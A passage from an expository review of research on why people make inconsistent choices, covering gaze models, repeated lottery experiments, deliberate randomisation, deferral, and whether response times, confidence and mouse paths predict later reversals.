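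This explanation assumes that gaze influences choice, but people might instead look longer at whatever they are already inclined to choose. The students' first looks were unrelated to their ratings, and 74% went to the left. Krajbich and colleagues also simulated a model in which the developing preference guides the eyes. It could reproduce the link between looking and choosing only if simulated gaze switched between the snacks more often than the students' gaze did. The researchers cite other experiments that shifted choices by controlling how long people saw each option, but they acknowledge that their own data do not establish the direction of cause and effect.

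Adding gaze to the standard model improves the overall fit by a small but statistically significant amount, raising the log-likelihood from −3,708 to −3,704. The more persuasive evidence for including gaze is that looking time and choice are clearly linked, while the standard model predicts no link between them.

### Two good options or two poor ones

People usually choose faster when both options are good. The standard model doesn't explain this, because it uses only the difference between the options. It predicts that a choice between snacks rated 9 and 8 should take as long as one between snacks rated 2 and 1. The gaze model predicts the faster choices, because when both snacks are rated 9, looking at one moves the total with a strength of 6.3, compared with 1.4 when both are rated 2. Another possible explanation is that the prospect of a reward makes people respond more vigorously.

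Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, tested the second idea, that attractive goods make people respond faster. Two groups, each of about 30 people, saw sets of four consumer goods they had already rated. They picked the best item in some blocks and the worst in others. If the idea were right, people should have responded faster to more attractive sets in both kinds of block.

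When people chose the best item, they were faster if the whole set was attractive, but when they chose the worst, they were slower. The two effects were about equally large. A follow-up experiment in which people received one of the goods gave the same result, so it can't be explained by the first choices being hypothetical. Having several items that suited the question made people faster, whether these were good items when they sought the best or bad items when they sought the worst.

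Frömer and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which each option has its own running total and the totals compete. The better an option suits the question, the faster its total grows. If several options suit it well, one of their totals is likely to reach the boundary early. The gaze model could produce the same pattern, but only if its ratings were reversed when people were choosing the worst item.

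Separately, a larger gap in value between the target item and the others made people faster and more consistent, whichever question they were answering. The overall value of the set had no significant effect on consistency. A quick answer can therefore mean that the person clearly preferred one option, or that they liked all of them. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) similarly warns against using response time alone to measure a problem's difficulty.

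### Uncertain and changing ratings

Two people may both rate a snack 5, one because they eat it every week and find it average, the other because they have never tried it. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, summarise research showing that uncertainty about value, like closeness in value, makes choices slower and harder to predict from ratings. Two unfamiliar snacks rated three points apart may therefore be almost evenly matched.

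Values can also change while people are choosing. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs. Each snack appeared several times, and by following the choices in order, the researchers found that the snacks' values to each person shifted during the session. Some choices that look like errors when compared with the original prices may therefore have matched people's values at the time.

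Excluding participants whose choices do not match their ratings can also make people look more consistent than they are. Li, Bainbridge and Bakkour (2022), in *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions*, recruited 61 people for a food-choice task and excluded 12 because the rating gap did not significantly predict their choices in the expected direction. They wanted to know whether people prefer more memorable foods, so they needed participants who took the ratings seriously. They acknowledge that the exclusions guarantee a relationship between value and choice among the remaining participants. Their sample is therefore unsuitable for estimating how strongly the rating gap affects consistency in general.

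## Facing the same pair of lotteries several times

Lotteries suit the study of reversals because an experimenter can repeat the exact payouts and probabilities, while each lottery's value still depends on the person's attitude to risk. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) credit Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee with showing in 1951 that closeness affects choices between gambles much as it affects judgments of lights and lines. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky gave people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between, and a large fraction of the participants gave different answers to the same pair.

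Most later studies report how often a person gave *mixed answers*, meaning that their answers to a pair were not all the same. This figure rises with the number of repetitions, so it is higher than the reversal rate. Someone who chooses by coin toss reverses on 50% of repeats, but gives mixed answers 75% of the time for a pair seen three times and 87.5% of the time for one seen four times. In recent experiments, people gave mixed answers in between a fifth and just over a third of cases.

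### Thirty-seven pairs, four times each

In the first experiment of *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 37 pairs of lotteries four times each to 103 students in Zurich, in random order and never the same pair twice in a row. They used the 20 other pairs mentioned earlier to estimate each student's utility function.

Every lottery had four equally likely payouts. Seven of the pairs came from an earlier experiment, whose designers had labelled four of them "hard" and two "easy". In one hard pair, the payouts were 13, 30, 51 and 81 points in one lottery and 19, 32, 38 and 86 in the other, so both averaged 43.75 points. One easy pair offered 85 points for certain against a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96.

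| Pairs | Gap in average payout, in points | Gave mixed answers | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hard pairs | 0 to 7.25 | 50.5% | 25–34% |
| 30 new pairs | 1 to 45 | 16.2% | 8–11% |
| 2 easy pairs | 15 and 50.5 | 1.5% | under 1% |
| All 37 pairs | 0 to 50.5 | 18.8% | 10% |

The reversal rate is the chance that two of a person's four answers to the same pair of lotteries, chosen at random, differ. It is 50% if the answers split 3–1 and 67% if they split 2–2. The published counts combine the splits for all pairs, so the rate for each group of pairs is given as a range.

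Even for the hard pairs, the reversal rate is well below the 50% that people reached with lines one pixel apart. Two lotteries with the same average payout may not appeal equally to a particular person. Someone who dislikes risk may clearly prefer the one with the higher minimum, while others clearly prefer the other.

### Predicting pairs and predicting people

Across the 37 pairs, the rank correlation between the average utility difference and average consistency was 0.71, so the utility difference accounts for roughly half of the variation in how the pairs rank by consistency (0.71² ≈ 0.5). But in the 3,811 single cases, each consisting of one person's four answers to one pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the utility difference explained only about 5% of the variation.

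Both figures can be right, because averaging removes most of the random variation in individual answers. Suppose that half the pairs have a 30% chance of producing mixed answers from any given person, the other half have a 10% chance, and nothing else affects consistency. The kind of pair would then explain only about 6% of the variance in single cases, since most people answer consistently either way. But if 103 people answer each pair, it would explain almost 90% of the variance between the pairs' averages. A factor can therefore strongly affect the averages but be of little use for predicting whether one person will reverse a choice.

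Real data also vary for other reasons. Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of a person's utility function, and some people choose less consistently than others at any given utility difference.

One pair, 103 points for certain against 98 points for certain, did not fit the pattern. The utility difference was about as small as in the hard pairs, but only 4 of the 103 students gave mixed answers. If noise added a random amount to the utility of each lottery, people should have made many more mistakes here. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this problem does not arise in models where the person's attitude to risk fluctuates instead, because the person prefers 103 points to 98 however cautious they are at the time.

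### Randomising on purpose

The seven older pairs come from Agranov and Ortoleva, who argue in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015) that many people vary their answers deliberately. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, at first spacing the repetitions far apart and giving no warning of them. Later they showed seven of the pairs three times in a row, after telling the students they would.

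When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave mixed answers to at least one pair. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still did. With repetitions in a row, between 33% and 48% of the students gave mixed answers to each hard pair, compared with at most 6% for each easy pair.

Explanations based on noise often assume that a person's mood has changed or that they have gathered new evidence since they last saw the pair. Agranov and Ortoleva reason that neither should happen when people knowingly answer the same question several times in a row. A student who wanted more evidence would have gathered it before answering the first time.

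Response times support this reasoning. The first time they saw a hard pair, students took 14.3 seconds on average to choose, compared with 4.8 seconds for an easy pair. When the hard pairs later appeared three times in a row, students took 10 seconds over the first answer but only 2.6 and 2.4 seconds over the next two. Those last two times were statistically indistinguishable from the times for repeated choices between 98 and 103 points, where students had nothing to think about and only had to move the mouse.

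The students' own explanations also suggest that they mixed their answers intentionally. Among 52 students who gave mixed answers when they faced the same pair several times in a row, and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 said they had done so on purpose. Most of these 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the different risks of the two lotteries. Six students said they had changed their minds, and one said they had been indifferent.

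Hedging had no obvious benefit for the students. The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round, so a student who chose each lottery some of the time was still paid for only one of them. Under expected utility theory, the value of a mixture is an average of the two lotteries' values, so it cannot exceed the value of the better one.

Agranov and Ortoleva therefore turn to a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the least favourable of them. Suppose lottery A is worth the same as a certain $10 under the first function and a certain $6 under the second, while lottery B is worth $6 under the first and $10 under the second. The person values each lottery at $6. A coin toss between them is worth more than $6 under both functions, so the person prefers the toss to either lottery.

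Some students were willing to pay for such a toss. Agranov and Ortoleva showed each pair a fourth time in the first part of the experiment and offered to flip a simulated coin for one token, worth five cents. Of the 80 students, 29% bought at least one flip, mostly for hard pairs.

Low stakes do not seem to explain the mixed answers. In a follow-up with 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, one of the hard pairs paid ten times as much, up to $45, and half the students still gave mixed answers to three repetitions in a row. In another group, who chose between payments on different dates, 34% also gave mixed answers, as did 42% of a group who chose how to divide money among three people.

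Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their case assumes people's impressions of the lotteries do not fluctuate randomly every few seconds. If they do, noise alone can lead people to choose differently when they face the same pair several times in a row.

### Were the hard pairs simply the close ones?

Agranov and Ortoleva also report that the utility difference had little power to predict mixed answers once they controlled for whether a pair was hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard and easy labels overlap almost completely with the utility difference. The lotteries' average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The designers had also selected the pairs in a pilot study, picking as hard those that split people evenly and took them a long time, as near-ties tend to do.

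A regression that includes both a pair's label, such as "hard", and its utility difference has to divide one effect between them. In the Zurich experiment, for example, students were clearly more consistent across all 37 pairs when the utility difference was larger. But among only the seven older pairs, the estimated effect of the utility difference fell by more than half when the researchers added labels for the hard pair and the pair with a dominated option.

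This reply is persuasive about the original regressions, but it may not account for everything that the "hard" label measures. Among the seven pairs, the utility difference explained 8% of the variation in consistency, and adding the labels raised this to 25%. The labels should not have helped so much if "hard" were only a cruder measure of closeness. The pilot may have identified near-ties more accurately than utility functions estimated from 20 choices could, or the hard pairs may have had some other property that made people inconsistent.

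Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the repetitions in a row are convincing evidence of a taste for randomising when the opportunity is obvious. But they add that warning people about the repetitions may have suggested that the experimenters wanted different answers. They also argue that people may have sped up because the lotteries had become familiar, while still recalling the lotteries' values afresh each time, with new noise. That is possible, but people who answered in about the time it takes to move a mouse had little time to evaluate the lotteries again. Their own three experiments never repeated a pair in a row, so the results mainly concern whether intention explains the inconsistency found when repetitions are far apart.

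### Chosen mixtures against repeated choices

In the second part of the Zurich experiment, the students saw the 37 pairs again and could choose a mixture openly and at no cost. For each pair, they picked one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries. An urn with three balls for lottery A and one for lottery B gave a 75% chance of A. A student who had earlier tried to get this mixture through repeated choices could have chosen A three times out of four.

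Students chose a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. They did so for 49% of hard pairs and 1.5% of easy ones, almost the same as their rates of mixed answers. Across the 37 pairs, a lottery's average share of the choices correlated at 0.97 with its average share of the balls. Judging by these averages, choosing a mixture and giving mixed answers look like the same behaviour.

In individual cases, however, the chosen urn matched the student's earlier choices only 144 times out of 945, or 15%. If every student had privately randomised with the probabilities of the urn they later chose, about 40% of the cases should have matched. The rest would have missed by chance. For example, someone who privately tosses a fair coin four times gets an exact 2–2 split only 37.5% of the time.

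In 581 (61%) of the 945 cases where a student chose a mixture, the student had earlier given the same answer all four times. If students had randomised independently with the probabilities they chose, this would have happened in only about 25% of cases. Students also turned down a free mixture in about half of the cases where they had earlier varied their answers.

The two behaviours are still related. Students chose a mixture in 51% of the cases in which their repeated answers had differed, compared with 19% of the others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that a near-tie makes people choose inconsistently and also makes leaving the decision to chance more attractive. Their test rejects the idea that people were using their repeated choices to carry out a precise mixture. It does not exclude a looser habit of sometimes trying the other option, especially as students did not know how many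 times they would see each pair.

### Coin flips, free and paid

The Zurich results are correlations, so in a second experiment Alós-Ferrer and colleagues changed the utility differences directly. They showed 225 people, recruited online, the same 37 pairs twice, once with the original payouts and once with a "tax" that halved every payout. Each time, people could pick a lottery or a free coin flip. Halving the payouts halves the difference between the lotteries' average payouts. As the researchers had predicted, people chose the flip more often with the tax, but the increase was small, from 4.7% of choices to 5.5%.

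It is also unclear whether closeness caused the increase. The tax also halved the stakes, which gave people less reason to think hard. Coin flips rose from 4.2% to 8.7% on the easy pairs, but only from 4.7% to 6.2% on the hard ones. Even after tax, one of the two easy pairs had a gap of 25 points in average payout, far wider than in any untaxed hard pair. If closeness were the whole explanation, people should not have flipped coins most often on the taxed easy pairs.

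The third experiment varied the price of the flip. In it, 221 people saw each of the seven older pairs four times without a coin and four times with one. Without the coin, they gave mixed answers in 32% of cases, more than in Zurich, partly because more of the pairs were hard. When they could flip a coin, they chose to do so 11.9% of the time if it was free, 5.9% if it cost 10 pence and 3.8% if it cost 50 pence. About a quarter of the participants paid for at least one flip, close to the 29% that Agranov and Ortoleva found.

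People who gave more mixed answers were barely more likely to choose the coin (correlation 0.07), and the utility difference did not significantly predict coin flips either. The researchers had preregistered both predictions, but they note that the design was poorly suited to testing them because it had no pairs of intermediate difficulty and a coin offers only one mixture.

At the end, 198 of the participants said they had noticed repeated pairs, and 167 of these said they had tried to be consistent. Of the other 31, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 mentioned hedging or something like it. Deliberate mixing therefore seems real but uncommon when nobody draws attention to the repetitions. Agranov and Ortoleva's far higher figure comes from students who knew they were about to see the same pair three times in a row.

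### When the attributes conflict

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design with different lotteries and 109 students in Rome. When the repetitions were spread out, students gave mixed answers in 34% of cases for easy pairs and 38% for hard ones. When the repetitions came in a row, the figures were 20% and 27%. Students who gave mixed answers to a pair in the first phase were more likely to do so in the second (34%, against 19% for those who had not). The label "hard" did not significantly predict inconsistency in their regressions, and they conclude that neither difficulty nor closeness in average payout explains the inconsistency.

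This experiment, however, had little chance of detecting an effect of difficulty. Payouts ranged from 0 to 30, and the average payouts of the two lotteries differed by 0 to 5 in the easy pairs and by 1.25 to 2.5 in the hard ones. In the pilot study, 71% of people chose the same option in one easy pair, and 68% in one hard pair. Manghi and colleagues also used average payouts without estimating utilities, so they could not tell how close a pair was for a particular person.

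Their results on closeness are also mixed. The gap in average payout had no significant effect in their first regression, but in two later ones, which included measures of conflict between the lotteries' attributes, a wider gap made students significantly more consistent.

The idea of conflict is the more useful part of their account. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 10 with 75% probability and 30 otherwise. The second had a slightly higher average and paid 30 half the time, but it paid nothing 37.5% of the time. In one easy pair, the lottery with the higher average also had the lower chance of paying nothing. Conflict between a higher average and a greater risk of getting nothing more than doubled the odds that a student would depart from their first answer.

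Manghi and colleagues interpret this as a strategy in which people occasionally try for the top prize when neither lottery is clearly better. They found that when students chose the lottery with the better chance of that prize, the choice was especially likely to differ from their first answer. But this link may be partly automatic. If most students start with the safer lottery, any change they make must be to the riskier one. Conflict could also produce mixed answers without any strategy, if a student happened to focus on the top prize in one round and on the risk of getting nothing in the next.

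### Complexity as a separate source of noise

Shubatt and Yang's work on trade-offs, described earlier, suggests why conflict between attributes might matter even when the utility difference is large. Complexity may have a similar effect. In *Noise and Bias*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe recent research in which people compute the values of complicated options less precisely and so make more errors. In the logistic model, closeness reduces the utility difference, Δ, while complexity reduces the person's sensitivity to that difference, β, and only their product can be inferred from choices alone.

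We have so far learned little about the size of this effect from the lottery experiments. In Zurich, the number of different outcomes in a pair made no significant difference to consistency. But no lottery had more than four outcomes, and all four were equally likely, so even the most complicated pairs were fairly simple.

People can also avoid complicated calculations with shortcuts, such as taking a guaranteed payout whenever there is one. In the model in *Noise and Bias*, such a shortcut reduces errors when it favours the better option and increases them when it favours the worse one. Pooling the two kinds of choice may therefore hide the effect of closeness. *Noise and Bias* separated them in a lottery experiment and found that errors were more common at small utility differences in both groups.

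The effect of closeness can in turn be mistaken for that of a mental shortcut. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, with a βΔ of 2, and so chooses the gamble only 12% of the time. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter leaves a 25% chance of $30 against a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the person still prefers the $30 option, but the utility difference is also cut to a quarter. βΔ therefore falls to 0.5, and the person chooses the riskier option 38% of the time. Noise could thus produce at least part of the shift towards risk that economists have long treated as evidence that people are specially attracted to certainty.

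### Permission to defer

If near-ties and conflicts make people inconsistent, letting them postpone such choices might make their other choices more consistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two experiments with headsets. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could select "I'm not choosing now", and paid for doing so only if the computer later drew that menu and they won a headset. The fee was £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second.

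No participant saw the same menu twice, so the researchers looked for contradictions between menus, such as picking headset A when B was available and later picking B when A was available. In the two experiments combined, 57% of participants who had to choose never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference was statistically significant in the combined data but not in either experiment alone.

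People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent by picking at random from the same menus. This left scores of 57% for the group that had to choose and 61% for the group that could defer, which reduced the difference between them from 14 points to 4.

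The effect was much larger among people who described themselves in a questionnaire as indecisive. In the most indecisive third of participants, 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. In the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. These comparisons do not correct for the number of choices, but they fit the idea that forced choices create contradictions mainly for people who struggle to decide.

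The researchers also ran a version with 15 pairs of lotteries, in which they found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups. The people who deferred were more consistent than both those who had to choose and those who could have deferred but never did. Because those who deferred chose which pairs to skip, they may have left out the ones on which they would have contradicted themselves.

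## Which choices people later reverse

Shops and surveys usually record a person's choice between two options only once, so nobody learns whether the person would reverse it. Even then, signs such as how long the person took to choose and how confident they felt might indicate whether the choice will last.

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, response time can help predict a reversal only because researchers rarely know exactly how hard a pair was for a given person at a given moment.

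### Slow first answers

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) analysed two experiments in which people saw every pair of options twice. In one, 39 people at Ohio State University chose between a sure amount of money and a 50–50 gamble, usually between a gain and a loss. They answered 138 of these questions without a time limit and then answered them all again. In the other, 41 people in a brain scanner chose between $25 that day and up to $54 7 to 200 days later. They had three seconds for each answer.

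| | Gambles | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Median time of first answers that people later repeated | 1.40 s | 1.17 s |
| Median time of first answers that people later reversed | 2.36 s | 1.36 s |
| Faster half of choices that fit the person's estimated preferences | 89% | 79% |
| Slower half of choices that fit the person's estimated preferences | 80% | 71% |

In both experiments, people were more likely to reverse choices they had first made slowly, even after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the estimated utility difference between the options. The difference in response time between reversed and repeated choices was much smaller for delayed payments, perhaps because the three-second limit cut off the longest deliberations.

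In the lower half of the table, 20% of the slower half of gamble choices conflicted with the person's estimated preferences, compared with 11% of the faster half. But four out of five slow choices still fit those preferences, so discarding slow answers as unreliable would mostly remove good ones.

Konovalov and Krajbich suggest several reasons why response time still helps predict reversals after the adjustment. The estimated utility difference may be wrong, or the same pair may be harder on one occasion than on another. In the earlier example, half the pairs have a drift of 0.5 and half a drift of 2. Suppose a researcher estimates the same utility difference for all of them. People will reverse 39% of their choices on the hard pairs and 4% on the easy ones. Slow answers will come mostly from the hard pairs, so they will often be reversed.

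All the pairs could instead be alike, with a drift of 0.5 on a random half of occasions and 2 on the rest. The reversal rate would then be 34% after a low-drift first occasion and 16% after a high-drift one. The link between first-occasion drift and reversal is weaker here because the drift on the second occasion doesn't depend on the drift on the first. A slow first answer still predicts a reversal, but only because it was more likely to be a mistake.

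A third possibility is that people start with a bias, for example towards risky options. Someone with this bias would take longer to choose the safe option, because the evidence must first overcome the bias, and would often switch back to the risky option the next time.

### Ranking people who gave the same answer

Response time can also distinguish between people whose choices are identical. In another of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, 61 people first decided whether to accept the same gamble, a 50–50 chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent, because 1.6 × 7.50 = 12. The 44 people who declined therefore probably weigh losses more heavily than that, but their answers do not show how much more.

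Among these 44, the slower people tended to be less averse to losses, as expected if they were closer to indifference. The rank correlation between response time on this one question and the loss aversion estimated from all 30 of a person's choices was 0.43. It was similar among the 17 people who accepted the gamble, at 0.41, but not statistically significant in such a small group. Response time is a weak measure of any individual's loss aversion, since the correlation among the 44 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their ranks. But it does help rank these people, which their choices on this question couldn't do because they all rejected the gamble.

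Using a few more questions improved the ranking. Konovalov and Krajbich picked between four and ten questions that most people answered the same way, and looked only at the people who gave that answer. The correlation between these people's median response times and their estimated preferences was 0.50 for gambles and 0.59 for delayed payments. In an experiment on dividing money with a stranger, it was 0.50 for one set of questions and 0.84 for another. Each group contained only 19 to 26 people, so the differences between these correlations may be due to chance.

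Konovalov and Krajbich then tried to estimate preferences from response times alone. A single response time can suggest how close someone is to indifference, but not which option they favour. Comparing response times across several questions can show which one. If someone takes longer to choose as the delayed payment grows, they are probably moving from a clear preference for the immediate payment towards indifference.

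Their most successful method used only the slowest tenth of a person's answers. It treats a long hesitation between, for example, $25 today and $50 in 50 days as a sign that the person values the two about equally. The researchers' model divides a delayed amount by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. The two options are therefore equal in value if 25 = 50/(1 + 50k), which gives k = 0.02. Averaging k over all the slow answers gives an estimate of the person's impatience. These estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with those based on choices. The correlation was 0.64 for gambles, and 0.44 and 0.56 for dividing money.

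The slowest answers are especially useful because people take a long time almost only when they are nearly indifferent between the options, whereas they can answer quickly however much the options differ in utility. A slow answer is therefore better evidence of a weak preference than a quick answer is of a strong one. These choices were all simple and usually took between one and three seconds, so Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complicated decisions.

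### What confidence adds

In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) asked people how confident they were in their choices and later gave them the same choices again. People were more likely to change their minds when they had been less confident the first time. This effect was strongest in people whose confidence reports were most accurate. Choices made with high confidence were also less likely to form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

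Confidence can improve on response time as a predictor of reversals only if it carries information that response time does not. In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2012) model confidence as reflecting how evidence develops during a decision. Whether confidence then adds information depends on the model. If the model has a single running total of evidence and fixed boundaries, every decision ends with the same amount of evidence, so only the time can vary. But if each option has its own total, the losing option may be far behind or very close when the winner reaches the boundary. Two decisions that each take two seconds can therefore end with very different margins, and a confidence report could reflect this.

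People may also know why they were slow. Someone who paused to reread a question can still report high confidence in the answer, while a researcher who sees only the response time might infer that the options were closely matched. However, researchers can record response times without asking an extra question, and asking about confidence might itself make people choose more carefully.

Folke and colleagues conclude that people use their sense of confidence when they face the same choice again. A simpler explanation is that closely matched options cause both low confidence and reversals. The link between low confidence and reversals was stronger among people who reported their confidence accurately, but either explanation would account for this, because inaccurate reports would predict reversals less well.

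The eye-tracking results offer some support for the idea that confidence plays a special role in changes of mind. Eye movements also reflected people's uncertainty, but did not directly affect whether they changed their minds. If every sign of uncertainty predicted reversals equally well, eye movements should have predicted them too. However, eye movements may be a noisier measure of the same uncertainty.

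Neuroscience News' *Being uncertain about a choice makes a change-of-mind more likely* describes an experiment led by Arkady Zgonnikov in which people occasionally changed their minds after an initial decision, without seeing the options again or receiving new information. These changes tended to follow long deliberation, and researchers in Dresden replicated the result.

### When response times reveal a preference

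Response times can sometimes prove which option a person prefers, whatever the distribution of the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer give the exact condition for this, which applies to someone who chooses between the same two options many times.

Their theorem assumes a random utility model in which the noise averages zero and larger momentary utility differences, whichever option they favour, produce faster choices. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y. Let Fₓ(t) be the share of the x choices that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) the same share for the y choices. The person likes x at least as much as y if

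p · Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every time t.

The person must have chosen x at least as often as y by any deadline the researcher picks. If they have also chosen x more often than y by some deadline, they strictly prefer x.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between x and y 100 times, and each picks x 70 times. Their response times are identical when they pick x, but Ben is much faster than Ana when he picks y.

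| Answered within | x choices (both people) | Ana's y choices | Ben's y choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 24 | 29 |
| Any time | 70 | 30 | 30 |

If these counts represent the true probabilities, and x also leads at the times between those shown, Ana prefers x. Ben may not prefer x, because he has chosen y more often than x within one second. His y choices could therefore reflect rare but very large momentary differences, as in the earlier example of asymmetric noise.

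The proof uses the fact that the average of a momentary difference D can be written as

average of D = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds

Larger differences produce faster answers, so P(D > s) is the probability that the person chooses x before a certain deadline, and P(D < −s) is the probability that they choose y before the same deadline. If x is at least as likely as y to have been chosen by every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, and neither is the average.

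The condition can hold only for an option that the person chooses at least half the time, because by a late enough deadline all the choices have been made. It always holds for the more popular option if choices of the less popular one take equally long, as in the simplest drift-diffusion model, or longer, as in Duffy and Smith's line experiment. It can also hold if choices of the less popular option are somewhat faster. If the person chooses x 70% of the time and y 30%, the condition fails for x only if, at some deadline, the fraction of all y choices made by then is more than 2.3 times the fraction of all x choices made by then.

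If one option has been chosen more often by one deadline and the other option by a different deadline, the data do not reveal which the person prefers. A researcher who knows neither the distribution of the noise nor how response time varies with strength of preference could explain the same data with a preference for either option.

Response times can also help predict choices between options that a person has never compared, if the noise is symmetric and utility differences relate to response time in the same way for each pair. Suppose someone chooses between tea and water 100 times, and between coffee and water 100 times. They choose tea within 1.2 seconds on 50 occasions, and coffee within 1.8 seconds on 50 occasions. With symmetric noise, the momentary difference in utility between tea and water exceeds its average on half of all occasions, and these occasions produce the fastest choices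 of tea. The average difference therefore corresponds to a response time of 1.2 seconds for tea and, by the same reasoning, 1.8 seconds for coffee. Since larger differences produce faster choices, the person must prefer tea to coffee.

The theorem requires many answers to the same pair, so a researcher cannot use it to decide whether to trust a single answer. It also assumes that response time depends only on the momentary utility difference, but in the lottery experiments, people answered faster as repetition made the pairs familiar.

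### Mouse paths as a rival predictor

Hesitation may also affect how people move a computer mouse. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated most of Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. In each trial, the students moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two lotteries in the upper corners. They had to begin moving within half a second, so that the path would reflect their deliberation. The researchers measured the area between this path and a straight line to the chosen lottery. The area is larger when someone first moves towards one lottery and then turns to the other.

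Students' mouse paths had larger areas when their choice differed from their first answer to the same pair, whether the repetitions were far apart or in a row. Response time had no significant relationship with these changes once the analysis included the path's area and the pair's difficulty. Adamo and Coricelli conclude that mouse paths predict the changes better than response time does.

However, they measured the path and response time on the trial in which a student gave the new answer. Their results therefore show how people move when they change an earlier choice, but not whether the path of a first answer predicts a later reversal. Konovalov and Krajbich used the response time of the first answer, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

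When the repetitions were far apart, the effect also came entirely from 12 students who had given mixed answers to pairs in which one lottery was at least as good as the other in every outcome. The other 37 students' paths looked much the same whether or not they departed from their first answer. Adamo and Coricelli expect noise to make paths more hesitant when people depart from earlier choices, so they take the similarity as a sign that the 37 were deliberately balancing their answers across trials.

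But in the simplest drift-diffusion model, noise doesn't make mistakes look more hesitant than correct choices, because the paths to the two are mirror images. The researchers also compared two simple models, one with noisy expected utility and one in which people deliberately flip a coin between lotteries of nearly equal value. The noisy model fit somewhat better, but they consider the comparison inconclusive.

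The results for repetitions in a row fit deliberate mixing better. The area was large for the first choice and then dropped sharply, as it would if students planned all three answers at the start. But for the hard pairs, giving mixed answers when repetitions were far apart did not significantly predict doing so when they came in a row. This weakens Agranov and Ortoleva's argument that the same deliberate strategy produces mixed answers in both cases.

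### Fast mistakes and slow people

Slow answers can be more reliable than fast ones. In *Response time and decision making*, Rubinstein (2013) analysed answers that students in 46 countries had given on his teaching website. In one problem, more than 5,000 students counted the Fs in a short text. There were six, but many students answered three because they skipped the word "of", which appeared three times. Only 29% of the fastest quarter were right, compared with 46% of the slowest quarter.

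Problems like this have a tempting wrong answer, and people need time to see why it is wrong. In the drift-diffusion model, the early evidence favours the wrong answer. But with two nearly equal snacks, there may be nothing more to discover, and a long deliberation mainly indicates that the choice is close. Konovalov and Krajbich recognise that researchers could interpret the same long response time as either careful thought or indifference.

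Rubinstein asked each question only once, so his data do not show whether the students would have repeated the mistakes they made quickly. They probably would have repeated many, because someone who overlooks the word "of" once is likely to overlook it again. People may therefore tend to repeat a quick answer even when it is wrong.

Another of his problems shows why the response-time theorem does not protect against such mistakes. Students imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains it. But 58% of the students chose the longer sequence, and they chose it faster.

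If one person repeatedly answered in this pattern, they would choose the longer sequence more often than the shorter one at every deadline. Under the theorem's assumptions, this would mean they prefer a bet that cannot be better and will often be worse. The theorem allows for any noise that averages zero, but not for a consistent misunderstanding, which would not average to zero.

Rubinstein found the opposite relationship between speed and mistakes when 729 students, mostly of economics, compared nine holiday packages in 36 pairs. The packages differed in destination, price, hotel and food. Students could say they were indifferent, and 91% did so when two packages differed only in the order of the details. Yet only 12% of the students avoided cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The median number of cycles was seven. Students with three or fewer finished about 90 seconds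 sooner than the others.

Simple rules may explain this. Of the 84 students with no cycles, 48 seemed to give absolute priority to one feature, most often the destination. Someone who always prefers Paris to Rome can answer many of the questions quickly and without contradiction. Fast, consistent answers may therefore reflect a simple rule, and they are weak evidence of how much someone would mind getting the other package.

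Some people are also generally faster than others. Rubinstein ranked students by speed on each problem and ranked those who had answered at least nine problems overall. The correlation between a student's rank on one problem and their overall rank was usually about 0.6. An answer that takes ten seconds may be slow for one person and quick for another, so a fixed time cut-off would often flag slow people instead of close choices.

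Konovalov and Krajbich avoided this problem in the table above by comparing each person's slower choices with that person's faster ones. They did not adjust for general speed when they ranked the 44 people who declined the gamble, which makes the correlation of 0.43 more impressive but also suggests that adjusting could improve it.

### When choosing changes the preference

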